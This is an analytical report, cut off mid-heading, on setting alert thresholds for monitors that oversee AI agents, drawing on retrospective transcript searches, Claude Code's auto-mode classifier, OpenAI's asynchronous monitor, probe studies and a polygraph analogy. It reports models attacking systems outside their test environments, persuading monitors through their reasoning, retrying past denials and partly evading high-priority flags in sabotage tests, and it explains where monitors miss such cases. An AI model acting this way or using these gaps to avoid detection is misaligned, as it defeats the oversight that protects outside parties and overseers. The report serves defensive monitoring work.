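If the invented programme flagged 1.9% of its traffic, it would have 19,000 flags a week and room to review only 50. Anthropic could afford that rate because Claude, rather than a person, read the flagged transcripts next. If Claude cost $1 per transcript and a person cost $100, reading 9.2 million transcripts would cost $9.2 million with Claude and $920 million with people. Letting another million innocent transcripts through the first stage would add $1 million with Claude, compared with $100 million with people.

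The runs had also ended weeks or months earlier, so no agent was waiting for an answer. Anthropic could let the search take as long as it needed, and could repeat it with better instructions if the first attempt went badly. But the delay also left the January incident undiscovered for about seven months, during which the affected party had no warning from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when the company knows about it.

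The most unusual advantage was that the attacks being searched for leave a simple trace. An agent that attacks a system over the internet has to contact an address, which will usually appear in its commands or their results. A text search that takes little compute can therefore discard most transcripts with little risk of losing a real case. But ordinary programming work is full of web addresses, so a scan that escalated only 1.9% of transcripts presumably looked for something narrower than any address, and each extra condition could exclude a real intrusion.

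Much sabotage leaves no such trace. A deliberately flawed safety experiment consists of ordinary code and plausible numbers, so no list of search terms would pick it out. To look for this kind of sabotage, Anthropic would have had to give Claude all 481 million transcripts, which would have cost $481 million on the same assumptions.

### Finding known cases again

The wider search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which is somewhat reassuring, but four is a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, finding all four would show with 95% confidence only that the search catches more than 47% of them. Counting the seven runs separately raises the figure to 65%, but four of those runs attacked the same company in the same exercise, so they are hardly independent tests.

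The four intrusions were also not a random sample, because they all came from one partner's test environments and Anthropic designed the wider search after finding them. The search would have produced the same result if there had been ten more intrusions whose transcripts contained no recognisable address.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot see. They catch and mark some, release them, and check how many of a second catch carry marks. With n₁ animals in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated population is

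N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Anthropic knew of four incidents before the wider search, which found the same four and no others. The capture-recapture formula estimates the total as 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, which implies that no incidents were missed. But the formula assumes that an incident found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the next. Incidents that are easy for one search to find are usually easy for the next, and then the formula underestimates the total.

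Searching a different kind of record, such as network logs, would be a better check. Casar asked whether anyone had collected these logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Network logs record connections to outside systems regardless of what the transcript contains. An incident that appeared in the logs but not in the transcript search results would be direct evidence that the search had missed something.

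Reading a random sample of the transcripts the first stage rejected would help much less, because the cases are rare. If the first stage had wrongly discarded seven incident runs, the sample would have to contain about 35% of the rejected transcripts, or 164 million, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Anthropic could learn more from a few hundred synthetic intrusions, provided they differed from the four it already knew about.

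"Nothing as severe" also does not rule out milder cases. In August Anthropic reported that automated monitors had reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found models exploiting various configuration errors, though no model had compromised a system outside the test environment.

### The offline monitor's results

Anthropic later tested the Opus 4.8 monitor and the filter behind it, which are part of its routine offline system, on the three incidents it had found in July. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack. It would also have flagged the internal research model's run, though probably only because that model eventually recognised the harm. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the agent's account of its situation. The company's newer blocking monitors did better.

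Lowering the threshold would not easily fix the miss. The monitor flagged around 1% of the nearly 1,900 actions in the Mythos 5 run, or about 19. If it also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary actions, a harmless run of the same length will have about 19 flags too. Any rule loose enough to catch the Mythos 5 run would then also catch a large share of long harmless runs.

The two successes would also be less certain outside the test, where the monitor could read everything, because Anthropic sampled only 0.2% of this kind of traffic. In the Opus 4.7 run the company studied most closely, the attack lasted about 250 actions. If each action is sampled independently and the monitor flags half of what it reads, the chance of at least one flag is 22% for that run and 63% across four similar runs.

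Any flag would then have to survive the filter. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the filter reduces false positives about 185-fold but in two cases also discarded most of the true positives. Anthropic argues that it would notice if its models were behaving very badly. The blogger doubts this because the company found these incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the sampling arithmetic supports that doubt.

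A person who reads the right transcript can still misjudge it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal workings. It concluded that the reasoning had been biased, and that it should not have based such strong claims on what Claude said it believed. Reviewers who read 50 transcripts a week can hardly investigate each one so thoroughly.

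### The review of contractor traffic

Anthropic used a far stricter threshold in another retrospective search, this one for misuse by people rather than sabotage by agents. Its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, during which roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges with the models. According to The Next Web, Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed everything the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk.

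| Flagged transcripts | Number | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Set aside by origin |
| From red-teaming, in which people test safeguards by trying to get round them | 378 | Set aside by origin, with a random check of 30 red-teaming transcripts |
| All others | 62 | Staff read every one |

Staff found no clear misuse, although a handful of conversations contained information that could serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes.

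Claude flagged about one transcript for every 111,000 exchanges. At the 1.9% rate from the search of 481 million transcripts, it would have flagged about 2.5 million. That would have been far too many for staff to review, because no second model filtered Claude's flags first. The strict threshold kept the workload small, but the strength of the clean result depends on how much misuse Claude would have flagged at that threshold, which can't be determined from the published counts.

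The largest reduction after that came from sorting the flags by origin, which removed 95% of them. This is an easy way to remove false positives, since people paid to test the safeguards are bound to write alarming messages. It also gives attackers an obvious way to avoid detection, by hiding among the testers. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors.

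The random check of 30 transcripts addresses that risk only weakly. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts and none showed misuse, as many as 34 of the 378 could still have been real cases at the usual 95% confidence level. Reading all 378 would have settled the question and taken about eight weeks at the pace of Anthropic's routine reviews.

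## Monitors that can stop an agent

The searches and weekly reviews described so far examined work that agents had already finished. A monitor that can stop an agent changes both sides of the cost rule, because a false flag interrupts somebody's task and a true one can prevent the damage instead of recording it.

The cost of a false flag depends on what the monitor stops. Suppose refusing a single action wastes 50 cents of computing because the agent tries again, while ending a long task wastes $500 of work. If both would prevent the same damage, the cost rule requires evidence 1,000 times stronger for ending the task. Review capacity may also no longer limit how many flags the monitor can raise. If the agent can continue by itself after a refusal, no reviewer has to look at the flag, and the false-positive rate only has to be low enough for users to tolerate the interruptions.

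### OpenAI's monitoring for developers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a monitor that reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and actions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor looks for signs that the agent is going beyond the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission. It runs asynchronously, so the agent keeps working while the monitor reads. If the monitor detects a potentially severe problem, the system can pause or end the conversation.

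A monitor that can stop an agent falls between an offline monitor and a blocking one. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may finish before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action. If an agent spends an hour copying files, an alarm after five minutes prevents most of the damage. If it deletes a database with one command, the alarm will probably come too late even if the threshold is very low.

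The guide also treats a flag as a reason to review the agent's actions, not as proof that the user broke a policy or the agent disobeyed. In some products the user is the reviewer, and can read an explanation, compare the agent's work with the request and let the agent continue. Users know what they asked for, and because they review their own flags, no central queue builds up as customers are added.

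The same false flag costs some customers much more than others. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* and the developer guide together describe these cases:

| How the customer uses the agent | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|
| Products that let users review the findings | Pause the chat, which the user may resume |
| Mobile, or accounts for which OpenAI retains no data | End the chat without a detailed explanation |
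| Programming interface, with requests the system can link into one conversation | End the conversation for good |
| Programming interface, with requests the system cannot link | Send an alert only |
| The separate Chat Completions interface | Nothing, because the monitor does not cover it |

A false alarm does more harm when a flag ends the work for good than when the user can resume it, so the threshold should be higher in the first case. OpenAI describes its thresholds only as "conservative". This presumably means that the monitor is quick to intervene, because OpenAI warns in the same sentence that it may still miss misbehaviour.

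### Claude Code's auto mode

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user's permission before most commands. In effect, this was a monitor with a threshold so low that it flagged nearly everything. Users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To find out how carefully people read the requests, a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have cared less than usual, but the decline suggests that the harmless requests had made them less attentive. OpenAI's users may review requests no more carefully unless pauses stay rare.

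Auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands, puts a classifier in the user's place. It lets some routine actions through and checks the others before they run. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. The second stage reasons at length about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates for each stage:

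| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives in 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses in 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses in 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false flags, along with about 11% of the correct flags on real actions. Anthropic measured the two stages running together, so these figures don't depend on the assumption that the stages make independent errors. But the 17% miss rate is based on only nine misses in 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

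After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. The user sees a notice naming the rule the classifier applied, and can allow a retry from a list of recent denials. An explicit request from the user overrides some rules, but not the one against sending data outside the organisation. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

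A false-positive rate of 0.4% is tolerable because the agent can continue after a denial. If errors are independent, an innocent session with 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one false denial. If every denial ended the session, a third of these sessions would fail.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of Anthropic's success stories. About 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, which Anthropic calls "evidence it's doing real work". At the published false-positive rate, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a denial even if the agents never did anything dangerous.

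The published rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. The classifier checked 160 actions, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the safe ones. Another 93 actions never reached the classifier, and counting them raised the overall miss rate to 81%. At that rate of false denials, an innocent session would reach three denials in a row after about 44 checked actions on average.

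Openly malicious actions are easier to catch. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts. Anthropic then made changes that cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. An operator who sets a threshold using obvious attacks may therefore greatly overestimate how often the monitor will catch an agent that misjudges a vague request.

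### From single actions to whole runs

Anthropic also tested auto mode on the three incidents it had disclosed in July and reported the share of actions that auto mode would have denied in each. The last two columns of the table show how soon Claude Code would have turned to the user at each denial rate, if denials were independent and evenly spread.

| Run | Actions denied | Average wait for three denials in a row | Average wait for 20 denials |
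|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | 7 actions | 30 actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 11 actions | 36 actions |
| Internal research model | 7% | 3,100 actions | 290 actions |
| Innocent work at the published rate | 0.4% | 16 million actions | 5,000 actions |

The rule of three turns a moderate difference between single actions into a very large difference between runs. In practice, denials cluster because the monitor may wrongly deny an innocent action again for the same reason when the agent retries it. False interruptions will therefore be more common than the figure in the last row.

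The internal model's run shows that a low per-action denial rate can produce a high per-run rate. If each action has a 7% chance of being denied, the chance of at least one denial in 50 actions is 97%. A monitor that ended the run at its first flag would almost certainly have stopped it, while auto mode would have let about 270 actions through before the twentieth denial. The per-run rate matters more when harm takes a long series of steps, provided that a flag stops the run, but when a single command can do the harm, only the chance of blocking that command matters.

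The percentages also come from replaying finished transcripts, in which the agent could not react to a denial. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after auto mode blocked it, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. Newer models may accept a denial more readily. In OpenAI's tests of a comparable approval system, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past a denial in 7.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

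Auto mode did far better on the Mythos 5 run than Anthropic's offline monitor. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve a command. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the offline monitor's input, the monitor's flag rate rose from about 1% to about 50%. But a monitor may need the reasoning to recognise a harmful plan behind ordinary-looking actions.

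### Work that looks like an attack

Anthropic does not use auto mode in cybersecurity evaluations, nor does it use its cyber classifiers, which stop customers from misusing its models. Both would flag too much. When Anthropic tried the cyber classifiers of three newer models on the incident transcripts, all three triggered on the instructions, before the agent had done anything. On the actions alone, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many before the agent reached the internet. One flagged turn is enough to end a session. If 40% of turns in honest exercises were also flagged, and the turns were independent, only 0.6% of those exercises would last ten turns.

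A different threshold would not solve this. Suppose half of real attacks include a network scan, compared with one in 10,000 ordinary programming tasks. A scan during a programming task then has a likelihood ratio of 5,000. In an exercise that requires the agent to attack a target, half of the innocent runs might also include a scan, so the ratio falls to 1 and the scan is no evidence of a real attack. A threshold that works for programming tasks would stop nearly every exercise, and one loose enough to let the exercises run would miss attacks elsewhere.

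Exempting capture-the-flag exercises can also make a monitor miss attacks that resemble them. Auto mode is instructed not to block the intended activity in such an exercise. The internal model's attack looked like a normal exercise, and Anthropic suspects that this instruction is why auto mode would have denied only 7% of the model's actions.

In August, Anthropic built a narrower classifier for these evaluations, which flags aggressive attempts to probe or leave the test environment and unexpected internet access. The agent may still attack its assigned target. When the classifier flags an action, the system blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending a task after one flag is reasonable because teams run these evaluations many thousands of times and can easily repeat one. The main risk is bias, because the evaluation will make the model look weaker than it is if the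 most persistent runs are the most likely to end early.

Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. But it built them in response to those incidents, so this is weak evidence that they would catch different escapes. It also put a modified version of the monitors into its training environments, because a model might otherwise learn to evade them. Outside evaluators must now agree to run a monitor that is given the scope of the exercise and ends any run that goes beyond it.

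OpenAI's controls against human misuse are looser for vetted security professionals and stricter for accounts it considers high-risk. On tasks that require a working demonstration of a security flaw, Astra completed 2.4% under the standard safeguards and 92% under the looser set. Those figures cover all the safeguards together, but they show how much legitimate work a single setting for all customers would block.

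Claude Code makes a smaller adjustment of the same kind. By default, its classifier trusts only the current project and its linked repositories. Anthropic advises organisations to list their own repositories and services, which removes the most common false denials without relaxing the rules for other destinations.

### Separate thresholds for stopping and for review

Suppose the invented programme, which can review 50 flagged agents a week, stops each one until a reviewer releases it. Some agents would wait for days. If it stopped only the five with the highest scores, someone on call could review those within the hour, and reviewers could read the other 45 in turn while the agents kept working. The programme would interrupt a tenth as many tasks and still detect as much sabotage, although it would detect some of it only after it had happened. If it also used the stopping threshold to decide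 which agents to review, it would miss any sabotage among the 45.

OpenAI simulated 50,319 of its internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol and graded the misbehaviour by severity. It flagged 0.083% of the tasks at level 3 or above, compared with 14.8% at levels 1 and 2. Stopping the agent at level 3 would therefore interrupt about one task in 1,200, while stopping it at level 1 would interrupt about one in seven. A stopping rule also needs to account for certainty, because the evidence can be strong for a trivial fault and weak for a disastrous one.

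A lower threshold for review also provides a second chance to catch sabotage. OpenAI's production monitor gives each problem a priority, and problems with the highest priority page the security team. In sabotage tests, GPT-6 Sol had some success at avoiding the highest priority. If the monitor still gives such a case a lower priority, a reviewer can find it later.

The threshold for stopping an agent does not always have to be higher than the threshold for human review. If the invented programme checked 100 actions in each of its million weekly transcripts, auto mode's false denial rate of 0.4% would produce 400,000 false denials a week. No team could review that many, but the agents could try again. For some high-risk uses, OpenAI pauses the model's output for a second check and resumes it if the content proves harmless, which makes a false alarm even less disruptive. Stopping an agent needs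 stronger evidence than review does when it destroys work or leaves the agent waiting for one of a few reviewers.

Two thresholds take more work to maintain than one. By the earlier formula, a limit of five false stops in a million transcripts requires a sample of about 600,000 innocent ones, ten times as many as a limit of 50. Separate pairs for programming, training and cybersecurity evaluations would make six thresholds, and the smallest category might never produce enough traffic to set its own. A new agent or monitor can shift the scores and put all six out of date. Staff also have to check that the stops work, since OpenAI warns developers that a message confirming a block does not prove the agent has stopped.

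A company without the traffic or staff for this could keep one threshold for review and add a short list of actions that always need a person's approval, such as deleting a production database. Claude Code applies such rules before its classifier runs, and writing them doesn't require a sample of innocent traffic.

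## Experiments that fix the false-alarm rate before the test

A threshold chosen from a sample of innocent traffic is useful only if it gives the same false-alarm rate on new traffic. Several experiments from 2026 test this. The researchers pick a false-alarm rate, find the threshold that meets it on one set of innocent cases, and then count false alarms and catches at that same threshold on a separate set.

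Many papers instead choose the threshold after seeing the test results, which overstates the monitor's performance. Pramod and colleagues measured this effect on attacks that split a harmful job into innocent-looking requests. They measured the share of attacks in which the monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the job. Fixing the threshold beforehand lowered that share by about 12 percentage points on average.

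### Gao's test of activation probes

Gao ran this kind of experiment on activation probes. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from them, such as whether an agent is about to obey a malicious instruction. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Because the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds almost no computation, and it can produce a score before the agent acts.

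The hardest of Gao's four tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case ten times. The probe used the model's activations just after the planted instruction appeared to predict whether the agent would carry it out. A case counted as a catch if the probe flagged at least one attempt in which the agent carried out the instruction, and as a false alarm if it flagged at least one attempt in which the agent did not. Many cases contained both kinds of attempt, so they counted toward both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

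| What the probe predicts | Clean cases used to set the threshold | Area under the ROC curve (AUROC) | 5% limit: false alarms / caught | 10% limit: false alarms / caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50% | 2.0% / 65% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 72% | 8.7% / 78% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction (activations at the last token) | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
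| The same, with activations averaged over the whole prompt | 100 | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 11% |
| Whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

The averaging probe had a high AUROC, 0.922, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. Both results are possible because AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, while a 5% limit lets the operator use only rates up to 5%. A monitor that caught nothing below a 5% false-positive rate and everything above it would have an AUROC of 0.95.

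Part of the gap arises because the 0.922 compares single attempts, while the 38 are whole cases. The sample is also small. Catching none of 38 is consistent with a true sensitivity of up to about 8%, and Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases, so the paper labels the result insufficiently supported. But a sensitivity of 8% would still be poor, and at the 10% limit the probe caught only four cases.

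In two of the tests, probes improved on the text-based monitors that Gao used for comparison. For high-stakes requests, adding a probe raised the share caught at the 5% limit from 38% to 64%. Gao had set a target of 80% at both limits, but no monitor reached it.

### False alarms per check and per run

Ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, give the 40% chance of a false alarm calculated earlier. Gao also calculates the possible range when the checks aren't independent. The rate per run stays at 5% if the same few innocent runs set off every check, and rises to 50% if every false alarm falls in a different run. An operator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on whole runs.

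In Raghav (2026), *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, an agent held a secret, such as a token for deploying software, which its operator had told it never to share. A second agent kept asking for it for up to 20 rounds. Before each of the first agent's outputs, a probe predicted whether that output would contain the secret. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of outputs in control episodes, where the second agent never asked for the secret.

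On new episodes with the open model Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 31 (82%) of the 38 outputs that leaked the secret. It also flagged 5.5% of the outputs in the 51 episodes in which the agent refused throughout. The 5.5% rate is the relevant one if a flag only sends one output to a reviewer. But if a flag stops the agent, the probe would have stopped 59% of these 51 episodes. The typical episode had 23 outputs, so the figure would have been 69% if the false flags had been independent. It was lower because they clustered in the same episodes.

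Raghav needed a much stricter threshold to stop only about one in 20 innocent episodes, and that threshold caught the leak in only 10 of 38 episodes. This result is slightly optimistic because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off. Requiring a second monitor to agree before stopping the agent did not help, because the second monitor read the same input as the probe and missed most leaks at such a strict setting. The best pairing caught nine leaks.

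Developers can control the false-alarm rate per run by recording the highest score that each innocent run reaches and setting the threshold on those maxima. Each run then counts once, however many flags it would raise, so the method allows for clustered flags without having to model the clustering. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule of this kind. A second model scores each step of an answer or conversation, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. Any alarm during a safe sequence counts as one false alarm.

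On mathematics problems, where an unsafe sequence was a wrong solution, the single threshold kept false alarms within the limit. It usually flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. Schirmer and colleagues compared it with sequential tests, which add up evidence over time. Those tests caught more wrong solutions, but much later, and one exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on solutions from one of the two models.

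A monitor with a controlled false-alarm rate can still miss many errors. When Schirmer and colleagues allowed false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong ones using scores from a model trained to check mathematics. It caught only about half when it used the solver's own confidence in each word, which requires no extra computation.

### How many clean cases a threshold needs

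To set a threshold, an operator needs clean cases, meaning cases known to be innocent. Suppose the operator has m clean cases and sets the threshold at their highest score, so that only a higher score raises a flag. If none of the m cases happens to score high, the threshold will be too low.

With α again as the limit on the false-positive rate, consider the score that a share α of all innocent cases exceed. The threshold breaks the limit only if every one of the m clean cases scored below that point. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so for independent cases the chance that they all do is (1 − α)^m. To keep the chance of a bad threshold at or below δ, the operator needs

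(1 − α)^m ≤ δ

Taking logarithms, and remembering that both are negative, gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Setting α and δ to 0.05 gives the earlier figure of 59. At 95% confidence, the figure is about 3/α when α is small.

Schirmer and colleagues also consider a weaker guarantee, that the false-positive rate stays within the limit α on average over many possible sets of clean cases. By their formula, this needs only 1/α − 1 clean cases.

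| Limit on false alarms | Clean cases for 95% confidence | Clean cases for a guarantee on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 9,999 |

The guarantee that needs fewer clean cases holds only on average across possible sets of cases, so it is a poor fit for an operator who will set one threshold and use it for months. With 19 clean cases, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the threshold's false-alarm rate exceeds the 5% limit. The average rate meets the limit only because other sets of 19 would have given thresholds that were much too strict.

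Using only the minimum number of clean cases also makes the monitor less sensitive than it could be. A threshold at the highest of 59 clean scores will on average produce false alarms in 1 of 60 new cases, or 1.7%, which is a third of the limit. With more clean cases, the operator can lower the threshold and bring the false-alarm rate closer to the limit with the same confidence. With 372 clean cases in the refusal test, Gao could put the threshold at the twelfth-highest score, where the expected rate is 3.2%.

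In the web-browsing test, Gao had only 23 clean cases, too few for even a 10% false-alarm limit, so Gao set no threshold. A monitor with no threshold raises no false alarms, and Gao warns against reporting this as a success.

Ten attempts at one task provide less evidence than ten separate cases, because their scores tend to rise and fall together. Also, nobody has checked that the "clean" cases in a company's own traffic are clean. In the invented programme, where 1 transcript in 100,000 contains sabotage, a sample of 30,000 has a 26% chance of including at least one real case. If a real case has the highest score, it raises the threshold to that score, and the monitor will then miss any sabotage that scores lower. Reading the few dozen highest-scoring transcripts in the sample before setting the threshold would remove most of this risk.

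### Scores with too few values

More clean cases do not help if too many of them share the highest score. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *PrefixGuard*, where they built monitors to predict whether an agent will fail its task. Their main monitor was a small neural network, but they also trained 48 simpler monitors that people could inspect more easily, across four kinds of task. In these, each step moves the monitor between a limited number of states, with between 8 and 64 allowed, and each state has one fixed risk score. At a 10% limit on false alarms, 25 of the 48 raised no alerts in any test run.

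Huang and colleagues traced the cause in a second set of simplified monitors, which also raised no alarms on the web-browsing tasks. They set the threshold using 136 successful runs, and the 10% limit allowed at most 12 of them to score above it. But between 15 and 62 successful runs reached the state with the highest risk. Any threshold low enough to flag that state would break the limit, so the monitor could flag nothing. The neural network did not have this problem, because nearly every one of the 136 runs had a different highest score.

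The usual measures would not have exposed the fault, because these silent monitors still ranked runs well, keeping 90% to 97% of the neural network's score on a standard ranking measure. They were silent only because the rule flags either all tied runs or none. If the operator instead flagged 12 of 15 tied runs at random, the monitor would keep four-fifths of the possible catches, but flagging 12 of 62 would keep only a fifth.

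Tied scores also make the results sensitive to small software details. An earlier calculation by Huang and colleagues used less precise arithmetic, which rounded away the tiny step that should have put the threshold just above the tied score. The tied runs were therefore flagged, and several monitors seemed to catch more sabotage than they could have within the false-alarm limit.

Pramod and colleagues found an even more extreme case in a test where every run contained a planted instruction, which the agent refused in the innocent runs. One monitor gave its highest score to 63% of the innocent runs and another to 86%, so neither could operate at a 10% false-alarm limit. The first monitor averaged five ratings from 1 to 10, which allows 46 different scores, but averaging couldn't separate runs that received five tens.

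The monitors were judging whether the conversation contained something malicious, and it always did, so a finer scale would not have solved that problem. When Pramod and colleagues asked the monitors about the agent's latest action instead, the first caught 99.7% of attacks within the 10% limit and the second caught 73%. An operator whose monitor produces too many ties should therefore look at what the tied transcripts have in common before adding decimal places to the score.

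### Thresholds on new traffic

The formula's assumption that future traffic resembles the sample failed in Gao's AgentDojo test. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% to 20% on new cases, depending on the monitor. The last-token probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, and Gao calculates that chance alone would produce so many only 0.17% of the time. The users' tasks were different, but the agent, the attack and the software were the same.

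A monitor's false-alarm rate can also vary widely between kinds of work. At the 5% limit, the text-based monitor in the same test gave two false alarms, an overall rate of 2.7%. Both came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14%. If a company's agents did more work in Slack, false alarms would increase even if the monitor stayed the same.

False-alarm rates stayed closer to the limit when the new runs came from the same tasks as the runs used to choose the threshold. Huang and colleagues divided runs of the same tasks between the sets for choosing and testing thresholds. With a limit of 10%, their neural network's false-alarm rate averaged 7% to 9% on web browsing and 11% to 13% on customer-service dialogues, depending on how far ahead it had to predict failure. All the monitors for the dialogues exceeded the limit, but they were tested on the same runs, so one unlucky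 split may explain most of the excess.

Setting the threshold on the monitor's training data is a more avoidable mistake. When Raghav did this, with a limit of flagging one innocent episode in 20, the probe flagged 29% of the innocent test episodes. A probe learns to give low scores to the innocent episodes in its training set, so those scores don't reliably predict how it will score new innocent episodes.

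The mix of innocent traffic can change too. Pramod and colleagues copied transcripts of attacks up to the agent's first harmful step, then had the agent refuse. Most of the models they used as monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals, even though the monitors were limited to flagging 10% of ordinary innocent work. If refusals rose from almost none of the innocent traffic to a tenth of it, and a monitor flagged 40% of them, its false-positive rate would rise from 10% to 13%.

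When sabotage is rare, an operator can at least notice this kind of failure quickly. Nearly all flags are false, so the share of traffic flagged is almost the same as the monitor's false-positive rate. If a threshold meant to produce 50 flags a week produces 100, it no longer fits the traffic. Too few flags may mean that the threshold is too strict. Gao's averaging probe raised no false alarms in 75 cases even at the 10% limit, which would happen by chance only about 6% of the time. The flag count doesn't measure whether the monitor has become worse at recognising sabotage, so the operator has to repeat the tests with synthetic attacks to check that.

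### Limits far below 5%

All five experiments set their main false-alarm limits at 5% or higher. Review capacity in the invented programme allows a rate of 0.005%, a thousandth of the strictest of those limits. Most of the experiments could not have tested a limit close to that low. Huang and colleagues' largest set of clean runs for choosing a threshold had 1,111 runs, which can support a limit no lower than about 0.27% at 95% confidence.

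We also can't safely estimate the missing results from the published ones. When Gao halved the false-alarm limit from 10% to 5%, the share caught fell from 78% to 72% in the refusal test, but from 53% to 5% for the last-token probe in the AgentDojo test. Getting from 5% to 0.005% takes about ten more halvings, so the share caught at that limit could be almost anything.

The monitors predicted refusals, failed tasks, wrong answers, obedience to an attacker, harmful requests and leaks under pressure, not deliberate sabotage. Gao did not test attackers who adapt to the monitor, and an agent trying to avoid detection might keep its score just below the threshold. Gao also did not measure the burden of reviewing or blocking, so the results cannot show which limit would be worth choosing.

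A large AI company could run the missing experiment on its own traffic. The hypothetical programme produces the 60,000 clean transcripts needed for a 0.005% limit on the false-alarm rate in ten hours. Measuring sensitivity at that threshold takes far fewer transcripts because it requires only attacks. With 300 independent synthetic attacks, the company could estimate the share caught to within about six percentage points, at least for attacks like those it had thought to construct.

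## Polygraph screening for spies at US nuclear laboratories

In 1999 the US Department of Energy, which manages the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, began giving lie-detector tests to its trusted staff to find spies or saboteurs among them. It faced much the same problem as an AI company with a monitor. Nearly everyone it tested was innocent, and honest and dishonest people could get the same score.

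### How the screening worked

The programme began after intelligence reports in 1998 suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the laboratories. Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, an employee at Los Alamos. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009), prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national security information. The Department first tested about 800 people in high-risk programmes. Congress expanded the testing twice, and by a later estimate it could have covered more than 20,000 people.

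A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance while they answer yes-or-no questions. In the Department's test, examiners asked about espionage, sabotage, leaks of classified information and unauthorised contact with foreigners. Examiners compare the reactions to these questions with reactions to others that should make even an honest person slightly uneasy. In one version, they might ask for comparison whether the person has ever broken a minor traffic law. A common scoring system rates each comparison from +3 to −3 and adds up the ratings. If the total passes a cut-off, the person has shown a "significant response", which amounts to a flag.

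Many laboratory scientists doubted that the test worked, and the Department commissioned a scientific review. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), points out that these cut-offs are policy choices and that programmes could set them differently. The review panel found little awareness of this among the agencies it consulted.

Examiners can also apply different thresholds without meaning to. In an experiment the panel describes (Szucko and Kleinmuntz, 1981), six experienced interpreters rated the charts of 30 people for signs of guilt on an eight-step scale. If all six had used the same step as the cutoff, they would have flagged between 27% and 76% of the innocent people, depending on the interpreter.

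### Two thresholds for 10,000 employees

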